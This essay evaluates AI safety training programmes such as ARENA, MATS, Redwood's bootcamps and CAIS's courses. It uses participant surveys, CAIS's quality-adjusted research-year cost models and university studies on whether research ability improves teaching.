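O'Rourke and McDougall admit that it was hard to measure what ARENA added, because people could learn the same skills online or from other programmes, but they still used the results to plan changes. They blamed the low scores partly on having tested the later material less, and planned to ask specialists for help. They also decided to break up the chapter on training large models and have participants build more of the code themselves. ARENA could find these faults without a research department, though it did need attentive teachers and honest students.

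Student feedback is less useful for judging whether a course covers the right subjects. Participants liked interpretability best, but O'Rourke and McDougall thought it took up too much of the course. They suspected that many newcomers chose the subject partly because ARENA and others had produced so much material for teaching it. A popular course can therefore keep people working on a subject after some researchers have lost faith in it, as Redwood's leaders had in interpretability by then.

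The latest round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and tests of language models, then did a project. Interpretability took up a third of the teaching days in 2023 and about a quarter of the teaching weeks in 2026. ARENA also added new interpretability methods and a chapter on alignment science by McDougall. If Redwood was right to change its mind about interpretability, ARENA has been slow to react, but researchers such as Nanda think the field still produces useful methods, which would be a reason to keep teaching it.

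ARENA reports that participants' average enjoyment rating rose from 8.9 out of 10 in September 2025 (27 people) to 9.7 in early 2026 (29 people). Such scores can't show whether in-house research improves teaching. Participants in both Redwood's second MLAB and the winter 2023–24 MATS programme gave an average of 9.2 when asked how likely they were to recommend the programme.

ARENA now judges itself by whether it finds good participants, teaches them the skills, introduces them to the field and speeds up their careers. It no longer judges itself by whether it helps people form their own views. That may still happen in discussions, but ARENA has less reason to notice if it doesn't.

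ARENA says its alumni have become MATS fellows and engineers at Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. These groups would soon notice if the graduates couldn't program, but ARENA would rely on them to report it.

### Shlegeris's comparison

In 2026, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving asked Shlegeris about the kind of work her team funds. He judged MATS at least competitive with Redwood, because MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad existed. He added that any rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working on MATS in its early days now looks badly wrong.

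His opinion carries some weight because he had reason to prefer Redwood's approach, which he helped create. But he also has ties to MATS. He has mentored its fellows, Redwood has hired at least one of them, and MATS lists him on its website alongside a board member. Coefficient Giving is one of MATS's largest funders, so he was giving his view to someone who had supported the programme.

The programs differ in several ways that confound the comparison. Redwood stopped after three bootcamps, while MATS has had years to improve and many more applicants to choose from. MATS also spends heavily on each fellow, providing a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel in summer 2026. Nobody has published a comparable figure for REMIX. Redwood also wanted to hire staff and answer its own research questions, while MATS wants more people doing good research anywhere.

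MATS is independent of any one laboratory but not of its funders. The head of AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, one of its donors, sits on its board, much as one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's. Donors also influence the selection of fellows. In winter 2023–24, the number of places depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

MATS can operate without in-house research only because other organizations do it. Redwood, universities and AI companies employ the mentors, pay most of their salaries and give them problems worth working on. MATS's results are therefore good evidence that researchers can train people effectively outside their own organizations, but not that people can learn research without experienced researchers. The hiring managers MATS interviewed said the field already has too few senior researchers to supervise all the promising newcomers,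 and every new programme that recruits them as mentors makes the shortage worse.

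## What surveys and cost models measure

MATS and ARENA mostly evaluate themselves by asking the people they trained. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, instead surveyed people who already worked on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked what had led them to that work. It wanted to evaluate its own grants and decide how much to spend on field-building in general.

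### What 329 people named in 2023

The 329 respondents in 2023 included employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The funder asked each for the four most important influences on their current career, without suggesting any. Some answers were as general as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Staff then sorted the answers into categories by hand.

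Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organization that the funder's capacity-building team supported. The table gives some of the results.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
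| MLAB or REMIX (included in Redwood's 9) | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, the predecessor of MATS | 6 | 2% |

The two most common influences, university groups and 80,000 Hours, don't do AI safety research. Students run the groups, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice. Yudkowsky works at a research institute, but his readers often discover him through something other than its research. Neel Nanda, for example, found LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Seven of the nine people who named Redwood meant its bootcamps.

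These counts don't show that groups without researchers do better field-building. "University groups" covers clubs at many universities, while Redwood had run three bootcamps. The counts also measure how many people an influence reached, and a student club can start someone on a career that a researcher later makes possible. CAIS, FAR.AI and Constellation are missing from the published list, which stops at five mentions, but CAIS and FAR.AI only started in 2022, and Constellation was then part of Redwood.

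The funder warned of several weaknesses in the survey. It had found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, which would tend to suggest people they had helped. Respondents knew who was asking, so they may have thought more readily of things the funder had paid for. The answers also mainly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. The funder says it tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

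### Seven mentions and a hundred participants

The seven mentions of MLAB and REMIX don't show what share of participants changed careers because of the bootcamps. The first MLAB had 28 participants, Redwood planned the second for about 40, and it expected 30 to 50 people at REMIX, for a total of roughly 100 to 120 places. Seven is 6 or 7 percent of that total, but this percentage is not a success rate.

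The division is wrong because the funder didn't survey everyone who attended. If 20 of the 329 respondents were former participants, the seven who put a bootcamp among their top four influences would be 35 percent of that group. If 60 were, the share would be 12 percent. The funder hasn't published how many former participants responded, so the share could be anywhere from 6 percent to 100 percent.

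Even the right denominator wouldn't give a success rate. Some of the seven may have been teaching assistants, like Max Nadeau, and some people may have attended both MLAB and REMIX. Participants who left the field were unlikely to get the survey. Respondents could also sincerely name MLAB even if they would have become safety researchers anyway, or leave it out even if it helped them a great deal, because four other things mattered more.

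The one-person gap between Redwood's bootcamps and SERI MATS is also a poor basis for comparing the two approaches, because inviting one different person could have closed it.

### How the 2020 survey changed with the question

The 2020 survey was smaller, but Open Philanthropy published much more about it, and the results show how much answers can depend on wording. Open Philanthropy reports that 217 of the 242 people it invited replied. Each received $200 for answering questions that probably took about three hours. Some of the advisers who suggested whom to invite worked at organizations that the respondents would be rating.

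Respondents first named their most important influences freely, then rated a list of 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when people used the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Local groups ranked higher in the free answers, at first or joint first, compared with fourth or seventh when people used the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing an organization or book from the list over one they had earlier put among their top influences.

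Open Philanthropy told readers they should perhaps mostly ignore its own high ranking, because it didn't know how often people were crediting it for the groups it funded and because it could see who had given each answer. This is a good reason to trust the unprompted question from 2023 more than a list of ratings, though knowing that a funder is asking can still influence people's answers.

The survey staff also had to divide the credit for programmes that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). When a respondent named the AIRCS workshops or the summer programme, the staff gave each organization half, a ratio that CFAR's Anna Salamon had recommended. The rule was sensible for bookkeeping, but it assumed how much MIRI contributed. Without that assumption, the survey might have helped show whether MIRI's researchers made the workshops better.

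Open Philanthropy's advisers also gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with 50. OpenAI did far better in the weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Weighting makes sense if some careers matter much more than others. But if the advisers and a training programme both overrate the same research, the programme's graduates will get high weights for doing it.

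In *Introduction & Takeaways*, a summary of the 2020 results, Rose called the survey primarily data about success stories. It captured little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started but never did. Finding out whether a programme selects or teaches badly would require asking those people.

### The Center for AI Safety's unit of research

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost models intended to estimate the value added by its own programmes and some run by others. Its staff hoped the models would help them choose between programmes and show other organizations exactly where they disagreed. Dan Hendrycks gave general guidance early on and did a few checks at the end.

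The cost models measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The definition assumes that the scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI models withstand attacks. Other work counts for more or less; a professor's year counts as 10 scientist-years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year counts as a tenth of one.

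For each participant, the models add up research over the next 60 years:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × k(t) × d(t) dt

Here s is the value of the person's expected role compared with a scientist's, including the chance that they become a researcher at all, and a is their ability. The other terms, which can change from year to year, are the time spent on research (h), the relevance of the topic (r), productivity compared with the person's peak (p), the probability of still working in AI (k) and a discount for research done later (d). A programme that gets someone into research sooner adds value because their time on research (h) starts earlier, when the discount (d) is smaller.

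The models do this calculation twice, once with the programme and once without it. They multiply the difference by the number of participants to get the benefit, then divide the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars to get a score.

In a simple example from the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, with a career running from two to 60 years from now. The programme moves them from a topic with no value for safety to adversarial robustness. With every other factor set to one, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The ten students together add 11.6, and dividing by the $0.2 million spent gives 58 QARYs per million dollars.

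### One summer school, step by step

The same post analyses Machine Learning Safety Scholars (MLSS), CAIS's 2022 summer programme. It starts with the simple assumptions and replaces them a few at a time.

| Step | What the model adds | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and numbers | A $330,000 budget, with 1.16 QARYs per student as before | 64 | 190 |
| Careers | Estimated chances of a doctorate and of each kind of research job | 90 | 270 |
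| Ability and topic | Ability of about 0.9, and a shift towards topics CAIS values more | 340 | 1,000 |
| Time | Lower productivity early on, people leaving AI, and the discount | 6.4 | 19 |

The first row implies about 55 students, fewer than the 63 who graduated. In the last row, each of the 55 adds about 0.12 QARYs, or roughly six weeks of an average scientist's time, at a cost of $52,000 per QARY.

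Most of the drop in the final row comes from discounting later research. The models reduce the value of research by 20 percent for each year it is delayed, compounded annually. An undergraduate entering the third year would finish a doctorate in roughly eight years, when a year of research would be worth 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of a year of research today.

The 20 percent figure is based on a guess that a research field might now have 20 percent more people if it had started a year earlier, and on the view that early researchers have more influence on a field's direction. CAIS thought even 30 percent was plausible. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research will require studying more advanced AI systems would choose a much lower rate, or even value later research more.

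### How far the ranking moves

CAIS used the models to evaluate eleven options, including two ways of funding researchers directly. Two others were hypothetical. A workshop with much smaller prizes scored 7,000 QARYs per million dollars, and a prize on a topic more relevant than trojans scored 9,900. The table gives the remaining nine and combines the results for students with those in CAIS's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023).

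| Option | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding an exceptional scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
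| Funding an exceptional doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

MLSS's ranking depends heavily on how the models treat time. Before the adjustments for time, MLSS scores 1,000 and the exceptional scientist scores 200, so teaching looks five times as good as paying for research. After them, MLSS scores 19 and the scientist scores 170, so paying the scientist looks about nine times as good. Her score falls much less because she starts immediately.

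Changing the discount rate alone can also change how the programmes rank, for example when one course's students start research in two years and another's start in eight.

| Discount rate | Value of a research year in 2 years | Value of a research year in 8 years | Advantage of starting sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.8 times |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.06 | 8.5 times |

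If the slower course produces five times as many research years per dollar, it is more cost-effective than the faster one at a 20 percent discount rate but less cost-effective at 30 percent. CAIS found a similar reversal in its own results. The student group, which includes doctoral students, ranks above every other student programme at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones. The undergraduate stipends score 85 times lower than the social event at the standard rate but rank first when the rate is very low.

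A reader who applied the unit to AI Safety Camp, another training programme, got a similar result. The reader first estimated ten years of research for every $30,000 spent, or 333 QARYs per million dollars. The 20 percent discount reduced the ten years to about four and a half. Assuming that only half the participants became scientists lowered the score further, to about 75 QARYs per million dollars.

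The estimates depend even more on how relevant CAIS considers each research topic. It values work on trojans (hidden triggers in a model) ten times as much as work on adversarial robustness, and work on making AI systems averse to seeking power 100 times as much. CAIS acknowledges that two reasonable views about relevance could lead to estimates of a programme's effect that differ by a factor of 1,000. That is much larger than the 72-fold difference between the best and worst student programmes in the table.

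The top-ranked social event has some of the weakest evidence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) roughly estimated how many people stayed for more than five minutes and counted them as attending. In the discussion of the professional models CAIS posted, a reader calculated that each attendee supposedly gained about half a QARY, four times as much as an MLSS student gained from a summer of full-time study. This is partly because the models count each professor as ten scientists. The reader still found it surprising that one social could have such a large effect, and suspected an inconsistency in the attendance figures.

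CAIS explained that its numbers came from asking people who ran the programmes how participants' research had changed, then adjusting the answers to make them consistent and to reflect its own staff's views. It described most of the assumptions as second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought". The organizers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme, so CAIS leaned towards optimism when it was unsure about other people's programmes. A reader asked which inputs came from feedback surveys and which from CAIS's own opinions, and the post doesn't make that easy to tell.

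### Did the Center follow its own results?

CAIS, a research organization, built these models partly to judge its field-building, and it published a poor score for its own summer school. An outside training company could have copied the formula, but it would have needed someone to estimate the value of trojans research, and CAIS had people who worked on the subject. If they came to think the research was less valuable, they could lower that one estimate, and the prize's score would fall.

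The models count it as a benefit when a student moves to a topic that CAIS favours, so they cannot correct for a mistaken choice of topic. If CAIS is wrong about a topic, a course that moves many students to it will still score well. The models also price staff time at average wages, which understates the cost of a course if the researchers who teach it would otherwise have done research worth more than their salaries.

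CAIS's later choices only partly fit the models' results. Departures from the ranking aren't necessarily failures, because CAIS said the models were meant to support decisions, not determine them.

| Programme | What the models suggested | What CAIS did |
|---|---|---|
| MLSS | Poor value | Had already ended it before publishing the models |
| Conference socials and workshops | Very good value, especially when cheap | Organized both in 2024 |
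| Undergraduate stipends | The best of the student programmes | Offered $2,000 scholarships, and listed master's students as eligible too |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Better than direct funding, but much improved by a more relevant topic and smaller prizes | Helped host a 2023 competition with a new section on attacking language models |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that the 2023 competition drew more than 125 teams. Adding language models may have made the topic more relevant, as recommended in its cost models, but CAIS could have had the same idea by following the news. It then offered $250,000 in prizes for safety tests through SafeBench, five times the award money in the trojan challenge it had modelled. SafeBench had a different purpose, so the larger prize pool doesn't contradict the cost models, but no published estimate supports it.

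The larger problem is that CAIS analysed a $5,200 party in detail but published nothing comparable for its most expensive programmes. The ranking omits the compute cluster, which took 70 percent of CAIS's field-building money in 2023, and the fellowship for philosophers, which was the main purpose of a $1.43 million grant in February 2023. The textbook and the courses on society and governance would be hard to include, because QARYs don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists.

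A reader of the student post asked whether CAIS had changed its portfolio because of the results or still used the method. The discussion there contains no answer.

### What would measure discipline

In a footnote to the models' documentation, CAIS admitted that asking organizers how participants had changed was not a robust way to estimate something so important. It recommended instead comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

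Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a good control group. Suppose a bootcamp scores its applicants and admits the top 100. Those ranked 81 to 100 and those ranked 101 to 120 are probably much alike, so a difference between the two groups two years later would mostly reflect the bootcamp. If 12 people in the admitted group and 8 in the rejected group were doing safety research, the bootcamp would appear to have raised the chance of doing such research by 20 percentage points.

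With groups that small, however, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Reliably detecting a 20-point effect takes nearly 100 people in each group, so most programmes would have to combine several cohorts. They would also have to record what the rejected applicants did instead. If many of them went to a rival bootcamp, the comparison would measure one course against the other, and a small difference could mean that both were excellent.

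A result like this would show that a programme works, but not that in-house research is the reason. To test whether it is, an organization could randomly assign students to take the same course from its own researchers, from researchers elsewhere, or from good teachers who do no research. Assessors who didn't know each student's group would then mark an exam and a short research project.

All three groups are necessary because MATS already relies on outside researchers. If both groups of researchers did equally well and beat the other teachers, a training programme would need access to researchers but not its own laboratory. The exam and project results might also differ, since supervising research is harder than teaching known material.

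Redwood, ARENA and groups in Oxford and Cambridge came close to running such an experiment by accident, since they all taught versions of the MLAB curriculum. But they taught different students in different years and revised the material as they went, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the teachers.

The most direct evidence that an organization's research guides its teaching would be a dated record of why its courses changed. For every topic added or dropped, the organization would note when its researchers reached the relevant finding, when the finding became public, and when the syllabus changed. If it regularly changed its courses before publication, or well ahead of schools without researchers, its research would be informing the courses in a way that reading papers couldn't. In a stricter version, the researchers would also write down in advance which results would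 make them cancel a course.

Redwood stopped teaching interpretability before MATS and ARENA cut back on it, as one would expect if in-house research helps organizations correct their teaching sooner. But Redwood had also just lost a large grant, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether its research or the lost funding ended REMIX, its interpretability program.

The funder's two surveys and the CAIS models include none of these three measurements. The course results that Redwood, CAIS, MATS and ARENA have reported come from people they accepted and, for MLSS, only from those who finished. Other organizations may have made such comparisons without publicizing them.

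MATS is probably in the best position to try such a comparison. If the unsigned account of its summer 2026 selection is accurate, it has scores for most of about 2,200 applicants. Comparing applicants on either side of the central review cutoff would dilute any effect, because only about one in five of those who passed got an offer. Mentors' rankings of their finalists would be more useful, if anyone kept them.

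## The case for combining, the case for separating

Until someone publishes a comparison like that, the people who run and fund these organizations have to rely on argument and experience. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued that more people should do field-building full-time, and she included replies from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. Universities provide another kind of evidence, since they have combined research with teaching for much longer than any AI safety group has, and several studies have measured whether good researchers are also better teachers.

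### Researchers who also build the field

Greenblatt agreed with Bergal that field-building is underrated and that too few people do it. Unlike Bergal, he wanted more of it to come from people who also do direct research. He thinks the two kinds of work complement each other and that researchers should spend a larger share of their time on field-building.

Two activities are complementary when doing more of one makes time spent on the other more valuable. Greenblatt's brief reply didn't explain how this happens, but others have suggested ways. *Are good researchers also good teachers?* (Palali, van Elk and colleagues, 2017) mentions that research keeps a teacher up to date and deepens her knowledge of the subject. She can also pass on habits of critical thinking when she discusses problems with students. Being up to date matters more in AI safety than in most subjects, because a method can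 go from promising to doubtful within a year, before anyone has written a textbook about it.

Researchers may also be more credible. A student deciding whether to leave a good job for AI safety has reason to listen to someone who made the same choice and has results to show for it. Bergal acknowledges that direct work can build the field by showing outsiders that there is something important to do. A researcher who reads applications can also tell an original answer to an open question from a fluent but empty one.

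A combined organization can also share fixed costs. Suppose a bootcamp would have to pay $200,000 a year for rooms, accounting and technical support, but a research group could provide them for an extra $50,000 because it already has most of what the bootcamp needs. Combining the two would save $150,000 a year. Separate organizations can get some of these savings by renting desks in a shared office, as the members of FAR.Labs do.

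Greenblatt's claim is about how people should spend their time, so it doesn't require their employer to run a training programme. Shlegeris, for example, works at Redwood and has mentored fellows for MATS, which full-time students at Stanford started in their spare time. Someone could accept everything Greenblatt said and still prefer separate organizations for research and training.

### Bergal's case for full-time field-building

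Bergal thinks many of the marginal hires at larger safety organizations could found a leading field-building organization, or help set the strategy of a new one, and would do more good that way. Her examples of larger organizations include Redwood, Apollo, METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. If a marginal hire, someone the employer only just decides to take on, goes elsewhere, the employer loses only the difference between that person and the next candidate. The gain from a field-building organization that nobody else would have started may be much larger.

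She relies partly on the multiplier argument and partly on her team's surveys, but says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. In 2021 she split her time between technical and capacity-building grants, then moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks opportunities for technical grants have improved significantly, but still considers field-building massively underrated.

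Bergal thinks the people best suited to the work are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject. Someone could have all these qualities and be an average researcher. She has also found that courses and events can change people's careers without being exceptionally good. If so, an organization gains less from having its best scientist run a retreat, and the case for leaving retreats to specialists is stronger.

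Shlegeris was more cautious, telling Bergal that he didn't know how many of these hires could do such work, but that those who could should strongly consider it. That number matters a great deal to her argument, because a person who writes good experimental code may be bad at recruiting staff, raising money or noticing that a participant is unhappy. Bergal's "many" could mean a tenth of the hires or half, and she gives no estimate.

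Fear of failure may also stop capable people from trying. One reader suggested that funders insure them by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone whose project failed and who couldn't find another decent job. Each person could receive at most $120,000 to $300,000, but the reader expected most to find work within a few months. Researchers who do some field-building while keeping their jobs don't need this insurance, which is a practical advantage of Greenblatt's approach.

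Bergal has an interest in the outcome, since her team needs good projects to fund, and two of the four supporters she quotes also work at Coefficient Giving. One of them, Trevor Levin, says field-building often has shorter feedback loops than other work. His claim and the older complaint that field-building's feedback is slow and ambiguous can both be true. An organizer knows by the end of a retreat whether people enjoyed it, but may need years to find out whether any of them became good researchers. Working researchers could help with the second question by judging what participants produce in the meantime.

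Some of the essay's readers disagreed about how recruits would contribute. One guessed that about half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and so would give less priority to attracting beginners. Another replied that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and most of it by helping others understand the situation and what they could do about it. If he is right, in-house research is less important to field-building, because recruits mostly need other skills. Someone else asked whether direct work should take priority if powerful AI may arrive soon. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, so most field-building would still help in time.

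### What combining costs

A chief scientist who spends one day a week on teaching gives up a fifth of her research time. That may be worthwhile if she is especially good at supervising, but her employer should count the time as part of the course's cost, as a specialized programme that pays its teachers has to.

Trainees are also likely to end up working on the host's agenda. Suppose each research agenda has a one-in-four chance of proving useful. An organization that trains 40 people on a single agenda has a one-in-four chance of preparing all 40 for useful work, and otherwise prepares none. A programme that spreads 40 people across 20 agendas also prepares ten on average, but it is very unlikely to prepare none, as long as the agendas don't all depend on the same assumption.

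Separate organizations also make it less likely that a good applicant is shut out by mistake. If three independent programmes each mistakenly reject 30 percent of good applicants, a good applicant who applies to all three has less than a 3 percent chance of being rejected by all of them. If one organization runs all three and reuses its first decision, the chance is 30 percent. Real programmes fall between these extremes, because they share funders and advisers and often ask the same people for references.

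An organization's reputation for one activity can protect the other from scrutiny. Universities have the same problem. Figlio and Schapiro (2017), in *Are great teachers poor scholars?*, decided not to measure teaching by colleagues' reviews, partly because reviewers who know that someone is a brilliant researcher tend to rate their teaching more highly. A donor who admires an AI safety group's papers could likewise overrate its bootcamp, and a popular course could keep money coming in for mediocre research. Redwood's close ties to its main funder made it even harder for outsiders to judge the two activities separately.

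Specialized programmes can have this problem too. MATS advertises papers that its fellows wrote with well-known mentors, so it benefits from the reputation of research it doesn't direct. But it has to persuade new mentors and fellows to join each cohort, who would find out from their predecessors if the programme were bad.

### Has field-building sped up AI?

The most serious objection in the discussion of Bergal's essay applies to both combined and specialized organizations. One reader argued that earlier efforts to build a field concerned with existential risk led, on a loose interpretation, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, he thought, those efforts had probably done much more harm than good, though he wasn't sure the companies should be attributed to them.

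Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that anyone who counts the costs so broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The same efforts produced a community with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people turn to it when they want to know what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but he also found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

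Bergal was more optimistic. She doubted that field-building had sped up AI enough to take away much useful preparation time. She thought that without the movement, people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. She also expects any future effect on the speed of AI to be much smaller, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for reasons unrelated to safety. One more engineer makes less difference to a huge industry than to a company with a few dozen staff. Her argument about future effects is her strongest because it doesn't depend on guessing how history would have gone, but it doesn't show that the earlier work was worthwhile.

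Another reader used made-up numbers to defend training programmes. If 10,000 people are making AI more capable and 1,000 are making it safer, a programme that adds 500 to each group lowers the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. Someone at MATS went further, estimating that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 people who made AI more capable.

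The ratio leaves out time. In the example, the capabilities side also grows by 5 percent, so the larger group of safety researchers may have less time before AI becomes dangerous. A third reader pointed out that safety research can have the same effect. If researchers make today's models reliable enough to sell, companies can earn more and build stronger ones before anyone has solved the harder problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. On this view, a programme may shorten the time available even if most of its graduates work in safety.

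An organization with its own researchers has some advantages in limiting this harm. Its staff may recognize which results would help companies build more powerful systems. It can also hire promising graduates before a company does, although a small group can't employ many. Redwood took on six people from its first bootcamp, and the others had to find work elsewhere.

However, a course run by an organization with its own research team can teach skills that any AI company would want. MLAB's participants, for instance, learned to build and train language models. Expertise also doesn't necessarily make people reluctant to build powerful AI. Anthropic's founders knew the technology well from working at OpenAI, and they started a company to build it.

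Habryka said he could often predict which field-building would be harmful. His rough test was whether it puts people where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A programme with no researchers could apply this test by choosing its partners carefully and tracking its graduates. A research organization that wants influence at AI companies might be less willing to apply it, since it gains contacts when its former trainees work there.

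### Do good researchers teach better?

Many academics assume that research improves teaching. John Hattie and Herbert Marsh looked for evidence of this after a writer for an Australian university guide advised students to avoid the university with the most research. Their 1996 meta-analysis, *The relationship between research and teaching*, combined the results of earlier studies that had compared the two.

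*One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (2004) describes Hattie and Marsh's earlier review of 58 studies, which contained 498 correlations between the quality of academics' teaching and research. The weighted average correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Differences in research therefore accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation in teaching. The type of university and the subject made no difference to this result.

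They also found that academics who spent more time on research tended to spend slightly less on teaching (a correlation of −0.17), but research seemed to take time mostly from other activities. Academics who spent more time on research produced more of it, but those who spent more time on teaching didn't necessarily teach better.

Many colleagues refused to believe that research and teaching were not linked. One academic told interviewers that anyone who saw no link "obviously lives on another planet to the one I live on". Hattie and Marsh therefore tested their critics' explanations on 182 academics at one university. The correlation between students' ratings of an academic's teaching and the academic's number of publications was 0.03. It was still close to zero among academics who believed their research and teaching helped each other.

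In this smaller study, the relationship was most positive among academics who spent the largest share of their time on teaching, and negative among those who spent the least. Redwood's researchers, who taught for a few weeks a year, were more like the second group. But 182 people is a small sample to divide into groups, and the pattern could be due to chance.

Hattie and Marsh warned readers not to conclude that universities should separate research and teaching. A correlation of zero means that excellent researchers are as likely as anyone else to be excellent teachers, so a university can still look for people who do both well. The correlation also doesn't show whether a university could create a connection if it tried harder. One large university they studied promised in its mission statement to link research and teaching, but they found few policies that did so. It gave awards for teaching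 and held dinners to celebrate research, but had declined to create a prize for combining them. A safety organization could make the same promise even if its research and training had little connection.

### Professors and lecturers at Northwestern

Most of the older studies measured teaching by asking students or colleagues, who may reward charm or easy grading. In *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?*, Figlio, Schapiro and Soter (2015) instead looked at how students did in later classes, using records from eight cohorts of first-year students at Northwestern University. For example, if a student took her first chemistry course with a professor and her first economics course with a lecturer outside the tenure system, they compared how she did in her next chemistry and economics classes, after allowing for how hard those classes were.

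Students learned more from the lecturers outside the tenure system. The difference came from the weakest quarter of the tenured and tenure-track professors, who did worse than their counterparts. Figlio and Schapiro later suggested that a university doesn't renew the contracts of lecturers who teach badly. If this guess is right, the lecturers taught better because the university could replace them, whether or not they did research.

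In their 2017 report, Figlio and Schapiro asked whether the better researchers among 170 tenured professors were also the better teachers. They measured research by major honours and by an index of publications and citations relative to others in the same department. They measured teaching by students' later grades and by how many students a professor persuaded to major in the subject. They found no relationship between either measure of research and either measure of teaching. For example, a professor at the 75th percentile for improving later grades was only one percentage point less likely to have won research honours than one at the 25th.

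The economists call these results "precise zeroes", which slightly overstates their precision. Their standard error for the honours comparison implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 percentage points less likely to 12 points more likely. This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Everyone in this comparison was a tenured researcher, so it can't show how they differ from teachers who do no research.

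The two measures of teaching were also unrelated to each other (correlation −0.025). Professors who interested many students in their subject taught them about as much as other professors did. Similarly, a field-building course that persuades many people to work on AI safety may not prepare them to do it.

### A lottery for students in Maastricht

Palali and colleagues had the advantage of random assignment. At Maastricht University's business school in the Netherlands, a computer places students taking the same course in tutorial groups of up to 16 and assigns teachers to the groups at random. All the students take the same exam, and the teachers usually divide the marking by question, so few can favour their own group. The economists had 5,934 student-course records and the publication histories of 83 teachers, 35 of whom had published in a top journal in the previous four years.

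| Students | Difference in grade with a top-journal author as tutor (scale of 1 to 10) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First-year bachelor's | +0.15 | 0.50 |
| Later bachelor's | +0.02 | 0.49 |
| Master's | +0.38 | 0.14 |

Master's students did better with a teacher who had published in a top journal, by a little more than a quarter of the usual spread in their grades. Having published at all made no clear difference. Palali and colleagues think this is because master's courses are more specialized and closer to the teachers' own research. They cite an earlier study in Rotterdam that found a similar pattern in student ratings. Students rated good researchers lower in the first two years of the bachelor's degree and higher from the third year on.

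The Maastricht result is weaker than it looks. The estimates for bachelor's students are so uncertain that an effect as large as the one for master's students could easily have gone undetected, so the data don't show that research matters more at the higher level. When the economists controlled for academic rank, the master's effect fell to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. Professors publish more than lecturers, so it is hard to tell whether students gained from the research or from something else about seniority. The university also assigned students at random but didn't randomly assign how much research each teacher did, so making a teacher do more research might not improve her students' grades.

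The students' ratings didn't reflect this benefit. Master's students rated teachers who had published in top journals about the same as other teachers, and later bachelor's students rated them about one point lower out of ten. Bootcamps that judge themselves mainly by participants' satisfaction could therefore drop teachers who were helping people learn.

### From lecture halls to bootcamps

The university results are most relevant to courses such as ARENA, which teach known material to a class. At Northwestern, teachers outside the tenure system did at least as well as professors in mostly introductory courses, which suggests that a good teacher doesn't need an active research career to explain how a neural network works. Their advantage was largest with students whose qualifications were average or weaker by Northwestern's standards. A bootcamp that admits only strong programmers might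 see less of a difference, because such students can recover more easily from a poor explanation.

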